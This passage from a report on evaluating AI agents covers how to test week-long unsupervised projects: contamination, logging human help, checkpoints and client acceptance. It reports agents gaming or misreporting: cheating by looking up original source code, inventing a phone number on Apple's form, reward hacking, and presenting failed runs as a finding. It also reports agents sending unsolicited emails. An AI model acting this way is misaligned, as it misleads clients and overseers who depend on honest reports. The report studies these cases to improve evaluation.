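The wording of the code task is also vague. "Reliably" has no number attached, although Marcus and Brundage later clarified a mathematics task by requiring success on 20 papers out of 20. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, a question on a site where people bet play money, changed "bug-free" to "reasonably" bug-free on the grounds that "bug-free" is untestable, which leaves its author to judge what is reasonable. The 10,000 lines also don't correspond to a definite amount of work. The original gotree has about 16,000 lines, which Epoch AI estimates at 2 to 17 weeks of work. At that rate, 10,000 lines could take from just over one week to almost eleven.

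In *When will a free and public AI be able to write working*, LordNPython (2023) asked a related question about programs of 50,000 or more lines. The forecasting site Metaculus annulled the question after a year, without an answer.

Questions about METR's time horizons are much more exact. In one, Manifold specifies the latest release date for eligible models, the date by which METR must report the result and which set of tasks to use. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has a threshold of more than 40 hours. But a horizon is an estimate from many tasks, so the answer could be yes without any agent having delivered a week-long project to a client. Resolving the question also depends on METR continuing to publish a comparable figure. In an informal poll, METR staff put the chance of a clear answer at around 60%.

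Bettors also disagree about who should run the test. Late in Manifold's market *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us*, one participant planned to film an attempt, while another, who had a lot at stake, wanted an independent developer to run it. Even an honest forecaster can struggle to score a loosely worded prediction. Planned Obsolescence had given AI only about a 20% chance of writing a publishable mathematics paper "from scratch" by the end of 2026. By August agents had proved new results, but several people doubted that the agents could explain those results well enough for a journal. The forecaster called the outcome ambiguous but felt that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit".

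### Projects with solutions already in circulation

Contamination can undermine a test even when the projects are chosen in advance. It occurs when a project's solution is in the model's training data or the agent can find it online during the run. Rewriting a well-known program carries an obvious risk of this. Desai and colleagues include a task to translate Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing servers, into another programming language. Agents can use the internet in 14 of their 20 tasks.

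In one test, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20 to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of those models' tasks, so the true rate is uncertain. Yang and colleagues therefore block the internet in their main test.

Blocking the internet does not remove what a model learned in training. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, which suggests that memory was not the main reason for their success, though Epoch AI does not rule out that it contributed. Making agents use a different programming language from the original is an unreliable way to correct for memorisation. When Yang and colleagues tried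 it, it lowered the scores of two Claude models and raised those of all three GPT models.

Projects without public solutions are safer. Epoch AI keeps three of its 25 programs private. An evaluator can also commission new projects or, as in the registration above, wait for clients to request them. A newly requested stock system will still resemble thousands of existing ones. That seems fair, because a freelancer also benefits from having built similar systems, and the agent still has to deal with this owner's duplicates and this accountant's export. Once the evaluator publishes the results, later models may train on them, so the next test needs new projects.

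### How much the brief gives away

A brief can also make a project easier by including a complete test suite, because the agent can then check every change and keep going until everything passes. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives this as the main reason agents do so well on software that is easy to check. Redwood estimated in early 2026 that agents' 50% time horizon on such tasks, when the work needs few new ideas, was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Some of the demonstrations behind this estimate had no solutions online, so contamination cannot be the whole explanation.

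Agents are worse at writing tests for a program than at writing the program itself. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 programs and planted an average of 74 faults in each program, with each fault breaking one requirement. The best agent's tests caught 55% of the faults. When the same agents wrote programs from the specifications, the best agent passed 93% of the reference tests. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), none of the four agents could turn a specification into faithful checks on more than 63% of 291 tasks. An evaluator who supplies a test suite is therefore doing work for the agent that it does badly.

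Even without tests, those specifications were far more helpful than what most clients would write. Their median length was over 5,600 words, and Egashira and colleagues had repeatedly revised them to remove ambiguities, because they found the ordinary documentation of such programs "severely underspecified". The bicycle-parts owner's two pages would be underspecified too.

Evidence on how much the detail in a brief matters is mixed. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), the share of tests that agents' code passed fell by about 33 percentage points as the researchers removed detail from the specifications. But in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), reducing the brief for five bug fixes to a bare description of what the user wanted raised costs by about 30% and hardly changed the success rate. The results probably differ because a bug fix starts from existing code, which shows how the program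 should behave. A new stock system has no such code, so the first result is probably the better guide to week-long projects.

Writing a precise brief can be a large part of a project. Cotra suggests that it might take two months to divide a six-month project into pieces clear enough for people who don't know the whole project. By the same proportion, a 40-hour project would need about 13 hours of preparation, leaving the agent with well under a week's work. The client should therefore write the brief as they would for a freelancer, and the evaluator should publish it with the hours it took to write. If tests are necessary, some should be hidden from the agent. *SpecBench* (2026) found that high scores on visible tests can greatly exaggerate how well a program meets its specification, especially on longer tasks.

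### When preregistration costs too much

An obvious objection is that all this is too expensive for week-long projects. The evaluator has to pay for computing and judges, find clients, and establish how long each project would take a person. A small preregistered sample could also miss the first signs of a new ability. An agent with a 5% success rate would have a 77% chance of failing all five projects in a sample. Kapoor and colleagues want early warning of what agents may soon do routinely, so for their purpose, missing those signs would be a serious failure.

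A wide search is a better way to find rare successes, but a success found this way shows only that success is possible. Preregistration still allows such a search. Vaccaro would let researchers explore as long as they label the results as exploratory and test them again under registered rules. Even a company that can't run a second test can disclose how many attempts it made.

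## Human help during the project, and why work with checkpoints does not count

A person can still do the hardest part of the work even if the projects are chosen fairly and the rules are fixed in advance. Suppose an agent is building the stock system for the two bicycle-parts shops. On the third day, a programmer at the AI company glances at the code and types, "What happens if a shop loses its internet connection?" The agent had not allowed for that. It adds a queue that stores scans until the connection returns, and the owner accepts the finished system.

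Noticing the gap may have taken more skill than anything else done that week, and the programmer did it, not the agent. Yet the company could describe the project as almost entirely autonomous, because the programmer wrote only nine words and no code. The length of a message and the time it took to write are therefore poor measures of help, and it is more useful to ask what the agent gained.

### What different kinds of help give the agent

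People can help an agent during a project by granting access, making repairs, providing information, correcting mistakes or setting a new direction. They can also help afterward by choosing the best of several runs. Some of these acts void a run, meaning it cannot count as an unsupervised success, while others only need to be logged.

| Human act | Example from the stock system | Effect on the run |
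|---|---|---|
| Access | Passing a CAPTCHA on a supplier's website | Log it |
| Repair | Restarting a server after a power cut | Log it |
| Information | Mentioning that one shop stopped using a supplier's codes in 2019 | Void, unless the rules allowed the agent to ask |
| Correction | Pointing out that the system subtracts returned parts from stock | Void |
| Redirection | Telling the agent to drop the phone app and build a web page | Void |
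| Choosing a run | Having five agents build the system and delivering the best version | Void as a single success; all five runs count |

Help with access and repairs is harmless because it deals with incidental obstacles. An agent's ability to pass a website's check for human users, for example, has nothing to do with its ability to design a stock system. With the other kinds of help, a person does some of the work that the client wanted the agent to do.

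The same act can belong in different rows depending on why it was needed. If a power cut stops the server, restarting it is a repair. If the agent filled the disk with temporary files, a person who clears the disk is correcting the agent's mistake. Supplying a password that the owner forgot to put in the brief gives the agent access, but reminding the agent where it saved a password gives it information.

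A repair should also restore things to how they were just before the failure and add nothing. An engineer who restarts the server and writes "the export looks fine, carry on with the scanner" has approved one part of the system and decided what the agent does next.

Choosing the best run is a form of human help, though it is easy to overlook because nobody communicates with the agent. A person who compares five stock systems and finds the sound one has done difficult evaluation work. Evaluators use a separate measure for this, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the scaffold starts five copies of the agent and selects one itself, the whole process is a single run because no human has helped.

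Voided runs have to stay in the total as failures. Suppose an agent attempts 20 projects, completes six alone, completes another six after a correction, and fails eight. Its unaided success rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%. Dropping the six corrected runs would raise the rate to 6 out of 14, or 43%, and counting them as successes would raise it to 60%. The 30% may be slightly too low, since the agent might have noticed some of the mistakes itself, but the evaluator can't know because they stepped in.

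### Watching for safety without steering

An evaluator can't responsibly leave an agent alone for a week with an email account and access to a firm's records. In AI Village, a project that gives several agents their own computers and real-world goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues cite this case when they recommend real-time monitoring, for example by a second agent that reads the first one's actions and flags anything strange.

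People can monitor an unsupervised run as long as the agent learns nothing from the monitoring. Alerts should go to those people, who should be able to intervene only by stopping the run. A stopped run counts as a failure, however well the agent was doing.

Blocking a single action and letting the agent continue, however, is a correction, even if the watcher's only motive is safety. If a watcher stops the agent from deleting the stock list, the watcher saves the project and the agent learns that something was wrong with its plan. Limits that the evaluator sets beforehand don't cause this problem. A rule that the agent can never email anyone outside the firm applies whether the work is going well or badly, so the agent can't learn from it how well the work is going.

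An alert may also go straight from the monitoring agent to the working agent without a person seeing it. In that case, the monitor is part of the scaffold, and the run is still unsupervised. AI reviewers are acceptable for the same reason, although the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues responded to AI reviews only by adding caveats.

### The iPhone app experiment

Few published demonstrations record human help in enough detail to apply these distinctions. Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every open-world evaluation they surveyed lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs, or cost reported alongside capability. They tried to supply all four in their own experiment, in which an agent published an iPhone app. It was the first in a series called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations).

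The app was deliberately simple because the researchers wanted to know whether an agent could get through Apple's submission process. That process requires a developer to set up security certificates, prepare screenshots, publish a privacy policy, complete compliance forms and answer any objections from Apple's reviewers. The reviewers would then decide whether to publish the app, and publication was the main test of success.

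The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an existing general-purpose scaffold. It had almost complete control of a virtual Mac, and it had its own email account and accounts at Apple and the code-hosting site GitHub. People spent about eight hours setting this up. They told the agent that it was being evaluated and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. It could message the team at any time, and the team checked on it once a day in case it had stalled without reporting it.

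In 45 minutes, the agent built an app for breathing exercises, put a privacy policy online and filled in the forms. During the ten-day wait for Apple's decision, the scaffold ran the agent every five minutes to check for a result, and these checks accounted for nearly all of the roughly $1,000 cost.

People intervened five times during the run. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these to Apple's requirements or to faults in their own setup. The scaffold crashed once, and someone restarted it. A person had to help with logging in and two-factor authentication because Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive security prompts. Apple's policy also required the team to approve the release of the finished app. In this report's terms, these were repairs and access. The final approval came after the work was over and did not change the app.

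The remaining intervention was avoidable. While monitoring the review, the agent could not find the login details the team had given it earlier and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing those details and offered a way past the two-factor prompt. The agent searched its memory and, without trying to log in, found an access key still stored where it should have been. It used the key to resume checking.

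Kapoor and colleagues describe this as a memory-management problem rather than a capability gap, since the agent recovered once somebody prompted it. That is a fair description of whether agents can handle Apple's login system, but it is too generous as a judgment of whether they can work alone for a week, because keeping track of what one has already received is a large part of working alone. The team member's suggestion gave the agent information, so it would void the run under the rules above.

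In another case, the agent needed help but did not ask for it. Apple's form asked for a telephone number, which the agent did not have. It had asked for help with the login details, but this time it made up a number, choosing one reserved for use in fiction. The team found out only when it reviewed the logs. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that telling the agent it was being evaluated may have encouraged it to invent the number. If so, penalising requests for help can lower the number of interventions by making the agent less honest.

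Apple approved the app despite the invented number, a sound switch that does nothing, and a store screenshot with obvious formatting errors. The reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment did not test how the agent would handle a rejection.

Although the experiment did not test week-long work, the result was a useful early warning. An agent had come close to publishing an app alone, and anyone wanting to flood the store with poor apps would have to do the eight hours of preparation only once. The researchers told Apple four weeks before they published.

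The most lasting contribution of Kapoor and colleagues' paper may be its advice on recording help. They recommend specifying what help people may give and how much, documenting when, why and how they step in, and releasing the logs so that others can check. They also note that treating the scaffold's crash as an infrastructure fault was a judgment call, and say that such reasoning is rarely visible in other evaluations.

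Reporting only the number of interventions would have been misleading in this case, because the same run could be described as having "five interventions", which makes the agent look dependent, or "one avoidable intervention", which makes it look almost independent. An evaluator should therefore publish the exact words of every message to the agent, along with what the agent was doing immediately before and after it.

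### What a checkpoint does to the success rate

The interventions in the app experiment were responses to particular problems. A checkpoint is a planned review at the end of each stage, in which someone sends back anything that is wrong and approves the rest. Many firms would sensibly use checkpoints with an agent, but they can change the success rate so much that the result is weak evidence of what the agent could do alone.

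Take a project with ten stages, and suppose the agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If a mistake at any stage ruins the project, an unaided agent finishes with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Now add a reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes and allows one retry, which also has a 90% chance of success. A stage can come out right in two ways. The agent gets it right at once, with probability 0.9, or it makes a mistake (0.1), the reviewer catches it (0.9) and the retry works (0.9). Adding the two gives

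$$0.9 + (0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9) = 0.981$$

and for all ten stages

$$0.981^{10} \approx 0.83$$

The same agent therefore finishes 35% of projects alone and 83% with a reviewer. To reach 83% alone, it would have to cut its failure rate per stage from 10% to 1.9%. The ratio between the two completion rates is larger for longer projects. With 20 stages, the agent would finish 12% alone and 68% with a reviewer.

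The reviewer would seem to do very little. The agent averages one mistake per ten-stage project and the reviewer catches 90% of mistakes, so the reviewer sends back about 0.9 stages per project. A company could truthfully report that its agent completed most of its projects with an average of less than one correction each, and readers would probably not guess that the agent would fail nearly two thirds of its projects without the reviewer.

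The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The stages are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't make another more likely.
- Every stage has to be right, and the agent never discovers its own earlier mistakes.
- The reviewer never rejects good work.
- The agent gets only one retry per stage, and its chance of success is the same as on the first attempt.

An agent that noticed its own mistakes would finish more than 35% of projects alone, which would narrow the gap. The assumption that a retry has a 90% chance of success is more doubtful, because an agent is more likely to fail at the stages it finds hard, and its chance there may be well below 90% even the second time. But a reviewer who explains the mistake makes the retry easier.

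### Feedback on real freelance jobs

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on retries. It tested agents on 322 jobs that clients of Upwork, a freelance marketplace, had already paid people to do. The jobs ranged from translation to software, and the researchers, who work at Upwork, chose simple, well-defined ones with a fixed price and a single deliverable.

Experienced freelancers broke each job into 5 to 20 requirements and marked the agents' work against them. A job counted as complete only if the work met every requirement labelled critical or important. When an agent failed, it could receive the freelancer's comments on each requirement and try again.

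| Model | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Retried jobs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

The models date from 2025 and ran in a very plain scaffold without web access, so their completion rates are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The differences between the columns are more useful. One round of comments raised GPT-5's completion rate by 71% relative to its rate when working alone. The gain varied with the kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 16 percentage points on software jobs (from 68% to 84%) but only four on engineering and architecture.

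Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the agents a second attempt without comments, so some of the rescued jobs may have succeeded only because the agent had another try. A future study could test this by randomly assigning failed jobs to a retry with or without comments.

Even with the comments, about four out of five retries failed. If retries in the ten-stage project succeeded 20% of the time instead of 90%, each stage would have a 0.918 probability of being correct, and the agent would finish about 43% of projects, compared with 35% alone. If half the retries succeeded, it would finish 57%. Upwork's retries covered whole jobs that an agent had failed, and a single stage may be easier to fix, so 20% is probably too pessimistic for a current agent. But the 83% completion rate, which assumes that 90% of retries succeed, is closer to what a very good reviewer and a responsive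 agent could achieve than to a typical result.

The effect of guidance can also be much larger than in the Upwork study. In one of the experiments that Kapoor and colleagues survey, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and resorted to reward hacking (satisfying the scoring rule without doing the intended work). With human guidance, one of them, Claude Code, succeeded, and its network could carry out multi-step computations that had not appeared in its training. A report of the guided version alone would have led readers to greatly overestimate what Claude Code could do unsupervised.

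A run with human checkpoints should not count as unsupervised, even if the reviewer approves every stage without comment. Checkpoints can help the agent even without catching a mistake. A reviewer who approves the database, for example, tells the agent that it no longer needs to check it. The reviewer may also have chosen where the stages begin and end, and dividing a project into sensible pieces is one of the skills that an open-ended project is supposed to test.

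### How much steering agents get in ordinary use

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how often people steer the agents they use in their own work. OpenAI's figures cover tasks that its researchers delegate to agents. Over six months of 2026, people intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition of its "research intern" as working under human direction. The company says that agents still need significant human steering, especially on more complex tasks.

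People also chose the tasks. OpenAI's staff set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue, while high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. eWeek describes the system as carrying out work in parallel around human researchers, with agents taking on "bounded pieces of the workload". If a researcher splits a month-long project into such pieces and checks each one, the agents work unsupervised only between checkpoints.

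The ten-stage example helps in interpreting OpenAI's figure. The reviewed agent in that example finishes 83% of projects but only 35% without a correction, so 58% of its successes involve at least one correction. Such an agent would seem dependable to the people who use it every day, but it would fail most projects if they left it alone. OpenAI's figure does not show whether this is true of its agents, because it comes from much shorter tasks and does not separate kinds of help.

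The results also call for caution because an automated classifier, itself an agent, judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. An intervention doesn't prove that the agent needed help, since a researcher may step in out of impatience or because of a new idea. To find out how often help is essential, OpenAI could randomly select some tasks on which researchers agree not to step in.

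According to Google figures reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some components of AI research and development are becoming automated, but that humans remain involved and the end-to-end process is not accelerating significantly.

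A code change is usually much smaller than a week-long project. If people take part in 88% of changes, few projects made up of many changes are likely to be finished without them. But the figure counts an engineer who gave a small hint the same as one who redesigned the change. It also reflects how Google works, and a firm may want its engineers involved in changes that an agent could have made alone. The figure therefore can't show that agents would fail at 88% of the changes without help.

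Both companies' data show how common steering is where people know these systems best. This is a good reason to ask for a full record of human help whenever a company announces that its agent has finished a long project. The data do not show unsupervised week-long work, and neither company claims they do.

### The value of partial automation

None of this makes supervised agents unimpressive or unprofitable. Suppose the reviewer in the ten-stage example is a developer who charges $80 an hour and spends half an hour on each stage. The review takes five hours and costs $400, while building the system by hand would take 40 hours and cost $3,200. Yi and colleagues give a formula for the project value at which such help starts to pay for itself:

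$$V^* = \frac{c_H - c_L}{s_H - s_L}$$

Here c is the cost and s is the success rate. H stands for the version with human help and L for the agent alone. Ignoring the cost of retries, the result is $400 divided by 0.48, or about $830. The reviewer is therefore worth hiring if the client values the project at more than about $830, which includes nearly every project that would take a person a week.

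There are signs of this value inside AI companies as well. OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, that attendance fell in 2026, and that one team stopped holding them. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, went further and called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article defines the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. His claim is hard to reconcile with the October finding of no significant acceleration, though a lab's position can change in a few weeks and an executive's interview is weaker evidence than a technical report.

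Partial automation can be worth billions of dollars without proving that agents can finish week-long projects unsupervised. The difference matters to the bicycle-parts owner, who cannot read code. The owner might notice that a scan does nothing, but not that two simultaneous sales corrupt the stock count. If the owner caught 30% of mistakes instead of 90%, the reviewed agent would finish 47% of projects instead of 83%. To reach 83%, the owner would have to find and pay a competent developer, which is what the owner was using an agent to avoid.

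### Questions to the client

Forbidding all contact with people may seem unfair, since human workers often ask their clients questions. A freelancer building the stock system would want to know which shop gets the last brake cable and what format the accountant uses. An agent that had to guess would have a harder job than the freelancer, and its failure might show only that the brief was incomplete.

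Freelancers ask their clients questions, so a test can let an agent ask them too, but this does not justify checkpoints. A freelancer who asks a question has noticed a gap in the brief, whereas a reviewer who raises the same point at a checkpoint has found the gap for the agent. The test can allow a fixed number of questions, as long as the agent initiates them and someone answers as an ordinary client would.

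An evaluator who times several freelancers to establish the length of a project can also count their questions to set the agent's allowance. If they typically ask six, the agent may ask six. Questions within the allowance should carry no penalty, because an agent that believes asking will count against it may make up an answer instead, as with the invented telephone number.

When the agent asks a question, the owner should answer only that question, in ordinary language and from knowledge of the business, without looking at the code. If the agent asks whether "BRK-CBL" and "cable, brake" are the same part, the owner can say yes. Adding that the agent should check for other duplicates among the brakes is unrequested guidance and voids the run. Written answers make this easy to check afterwards.

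Requests for feedback, such as "Is there anything wrong with this?", are harder to deal with. Freelancers do show their clients drafts, but an agent that asks this at the end of every stage is using its question allowance as a set of checkpoints. The simplest solution is to restrict questions to facts about the business and what the client wants. An evaluator who thinks one draft review is normal for this kind of work can allow it, provided that the human workers in the comparison get the same and the published result mentions it. "Completed after six answers and one client review" is a weaker claim than "completed alone", but readers can tell exactly how much help the agent had.

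Existing studies provide little evidence of how well agents would use such an allowance. Yi and colleagues told the freelancers who screened their jobs to look for ones that needed no substantial follow-up questions, so their agents seldom had to work out what to ask. Open-ended projects raise many such questions. An agent that never asks about the last brake cable should get credit if it still chooses a sensible rule, but if the owner can't use the rule, the agent has failed just as a freelancer who didn't ask would have.

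## Acceptance of the finished work by a client

The agent has asked its questions, built the stock system and handed it over. The owner of the bicycle-parts shops, who can't read code, tests it for five minutes by scanning a few brake cables. The count falls on both shops' screens, and the owner is ready to pay. Whether the run counts as a success depends on who judges the system and how closely they examine it.

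An evaluator can choose among at least five judges, or combine them:

| Judge | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | Checks thousands of cases cheaply and consistently | Covers only what somebody thought to test |
| Expert with a checklist | Can find faults that a client would not see | Can give credit for many small things when the whole is unusable |
| Blind comparison with a professional's work | Holds agents and people to the same standard | Needs a second, human version of every project |
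| Client who pays | Knows what the work is for and loses money on a bad decision | May overlook serious faults, or refuse sound work |
| Use over several months | Exposes faults that appear only in real conditions | Is slow, and other things change in the meantime |

### Code that passes its tests

METR has twice compared automatic tests with human review of the same code. For its *Research Update*, published in August 2025, METR took 18 improvements that developers had already made to two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. Each had taken the developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same improvements without seeing the developers' tests. Its code passed all the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

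METR then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand to judge whether the project could merge the code, meaning adopt it into the official version, without substantial further work. None of the 15 met this standard, including four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests had not detected.

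The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair an attempt that had passed, about a third of the average time the developers had spent on the whole job. The estimate is rough because the reviewers were not the original developers.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and METR ran it in a basic scaffold, so its failure rate is no guide to current agents. The pattern of faults is more useful, although the sample was tiny: poor documentation and formatting were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed them. If that is generally true, a higher test score doesn't imply that the rest of the work has improved. Large open-source projects are also unusually strict about documentation and formatting. The bicycle-parts owner wouldn't care about formatting, but the next developer to work on the system might.

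The 2025 reviewers were METR's own staff, who could only guess what a project would accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) instead used project maintainers, who decide which pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, to accept. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real software problems.

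Maintainers are not perfectly consistent and might also reject good code written by a person, so METR used human-written contributions as a baseline. For example, if maintainers approved 80% of the human contributions and 40% of the AI contributions that pass the tests, the AI's adjusted approval rate would be 40/80, or 50%. METR's estimate of about one half already includes this kind of adjustment. Before the adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*.

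METR does not treat this as a fixed limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually receive comments and revise.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can fail a different solution that works just as well. A test for the stock system might look for a column called "quantity" and fail a sound system that calls it "in stock". Because tests can wrongly pass or fail a system, an evaluator who relies on them should have people review samples of both the passes and the failures.

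### Checklists and professional standards

An expert can judge things that no test covers, such as whether a chart is clear or a research plan makes sense. Epoch AI tried this with its own office work, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff turned the standards they apply to each other's work into checklists and used them to mark the models' work.

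*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An agent can meet checklist requirements by running an experiment and writing it up, even if the client receives a false conclusion.

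*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two newest models and four others, and still none met the standard for employees. But agents can reach the standard on simpler work. Epoch AI had removed a basic charting task from the first trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step.

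The percentage of requirements met is therefore a poor measure of acceptance. An evaluator who uses a checklist should mark the essential requirements in advance and fail the project if any of them is unmet. Yi and colleagues did this with the Upwork jobs.

The best-informed expert is somebody who has already done the same project. Kirgis and colleagues used such experts as graders. They took research questions from unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to avoid contamination. The original authors judged the two papers the agents wrote to be clear rejections. Twelve coauthors predicted the results beforehand. The team also published the reviews and the full logs, so a reader who suspects the graders of bias can check whether the papers have the faults they describe.

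That openness makes the two rejections more convincing than one would expect from so few projects. But the reviewers were academics, who care about originality and rigour. A company that wanted a quick answer to the same question might have accepted less, though conclusions drawn from a small invented dataset would probably have been of little use to it either.

### The Remote Labor Index

The largest published test of whether clients would accept agents' work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It contains 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. Together they represent over 6,000 hours of human work, worth about $140,000. One client wanted five short animations of a new pair of earbuds, and another wanted a bathroom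 design with floor plans and six furniture layouts for an apartment.

Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers, collected 550 projects and removed those that were incomplete or unsuitable. Each remaining project has a brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's finished version. The agent gets the brief and the files, is told not to ask questions, and works without help.

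Raters then compare the agent's work with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It is acceptable and also better than the professional's work.

The automation rate is the share of projects that receive the second or third verdict. Three raters judge each project, and the majority decides the verdict. They are trained to overlook small flaws in the agent's work if the professional's version has similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy the items and still look unprofessional, especially in design.

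They also looked for wrong verdicts by reviewing every case in which the raters had approved an agent's work. They then checked 50 randomly chosen projects and found no acceptable work that the raters had rejected, which puts the rate of such errors below about 5.8% with 95% confidence.

The best score has risen quickly:

| Results published | Agent's model or name | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
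| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July scores are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November scores are from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Out of 240 projects, 2.5% is six and 41.3% is 99.

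Some reports give Fable 5 a slightly higher score. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the score as 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%.

The agents' setup also improved between October and July. In the original test, no agent spent more than $30 on a project, and sessions in one of the main scaffolds ended after an hour by default. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50 or, for Fable 5, $150. The scaffold also included a second agent that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects better scaffolds and larger budgets as well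 as better models. This complicates forecasts based on the trend, but the scores are still fair because a client who uses an agent gets the model and the scaffold together.

Fable 5's failures were also less obvious than those in the original test, where raters found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliveries, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. In that test, one agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked convincing at first, but on closer inspection the Center for AI Safety judged the prongs that hold the stone unprofessional.

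### How many of the projects last a week

The professionals reported their own working times for 84% of the projects in the index. The mean was 28.9 hours, the median was 11.5 and the longest project took 450. A typical project is therefore about a day and a half of work, and a few very long ones raise the average.

Mazeika and colleagues do not say how many projects exceed 40 hours, but their figures allow an estimate. They describe the times as roughly log-normal, which means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. The width of that curve, σ, follows from the mean and the median:

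$$\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{28.9}{11.5}} \approx 1.36$$

The share of projects above 40 hours is then

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(40/11.5)}{1.36}\right) \approx 0.18$$

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. This gives about 43 of the 240 projects. The same calculation puts about 24 projects between 30 and 50 hours, the range that would count as a week's work under the registration for the stock systems.

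The Center for AI Safety found that success rates for the models it tested stayed level or rose slightly as the time a person would need for a project increased. The models failed at some tasks that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

If this is still true of Fable 5.2, it should succeed on about two fifths of the week-long projects, or ten out of 24. That would strongly support the possibility claim and give some initial support to the reliability claim. With so few projects, however, ten successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 61%. A breakdown of the 99 successes by project length would be more informative than the overall score.

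Some of the long projects may have few steps that depend on one another. An illustrator may need a week because drawing by hand is slow, while an image generator skips the drawing. METR's software tasks probably have longer chains of dependent steps, which would explain why length predicts failure on them but not on the index. The evaluator of a week-long demonstration should choose projects with many dependent steps, or at least report how many each project has.

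### What raters can't tell about clients

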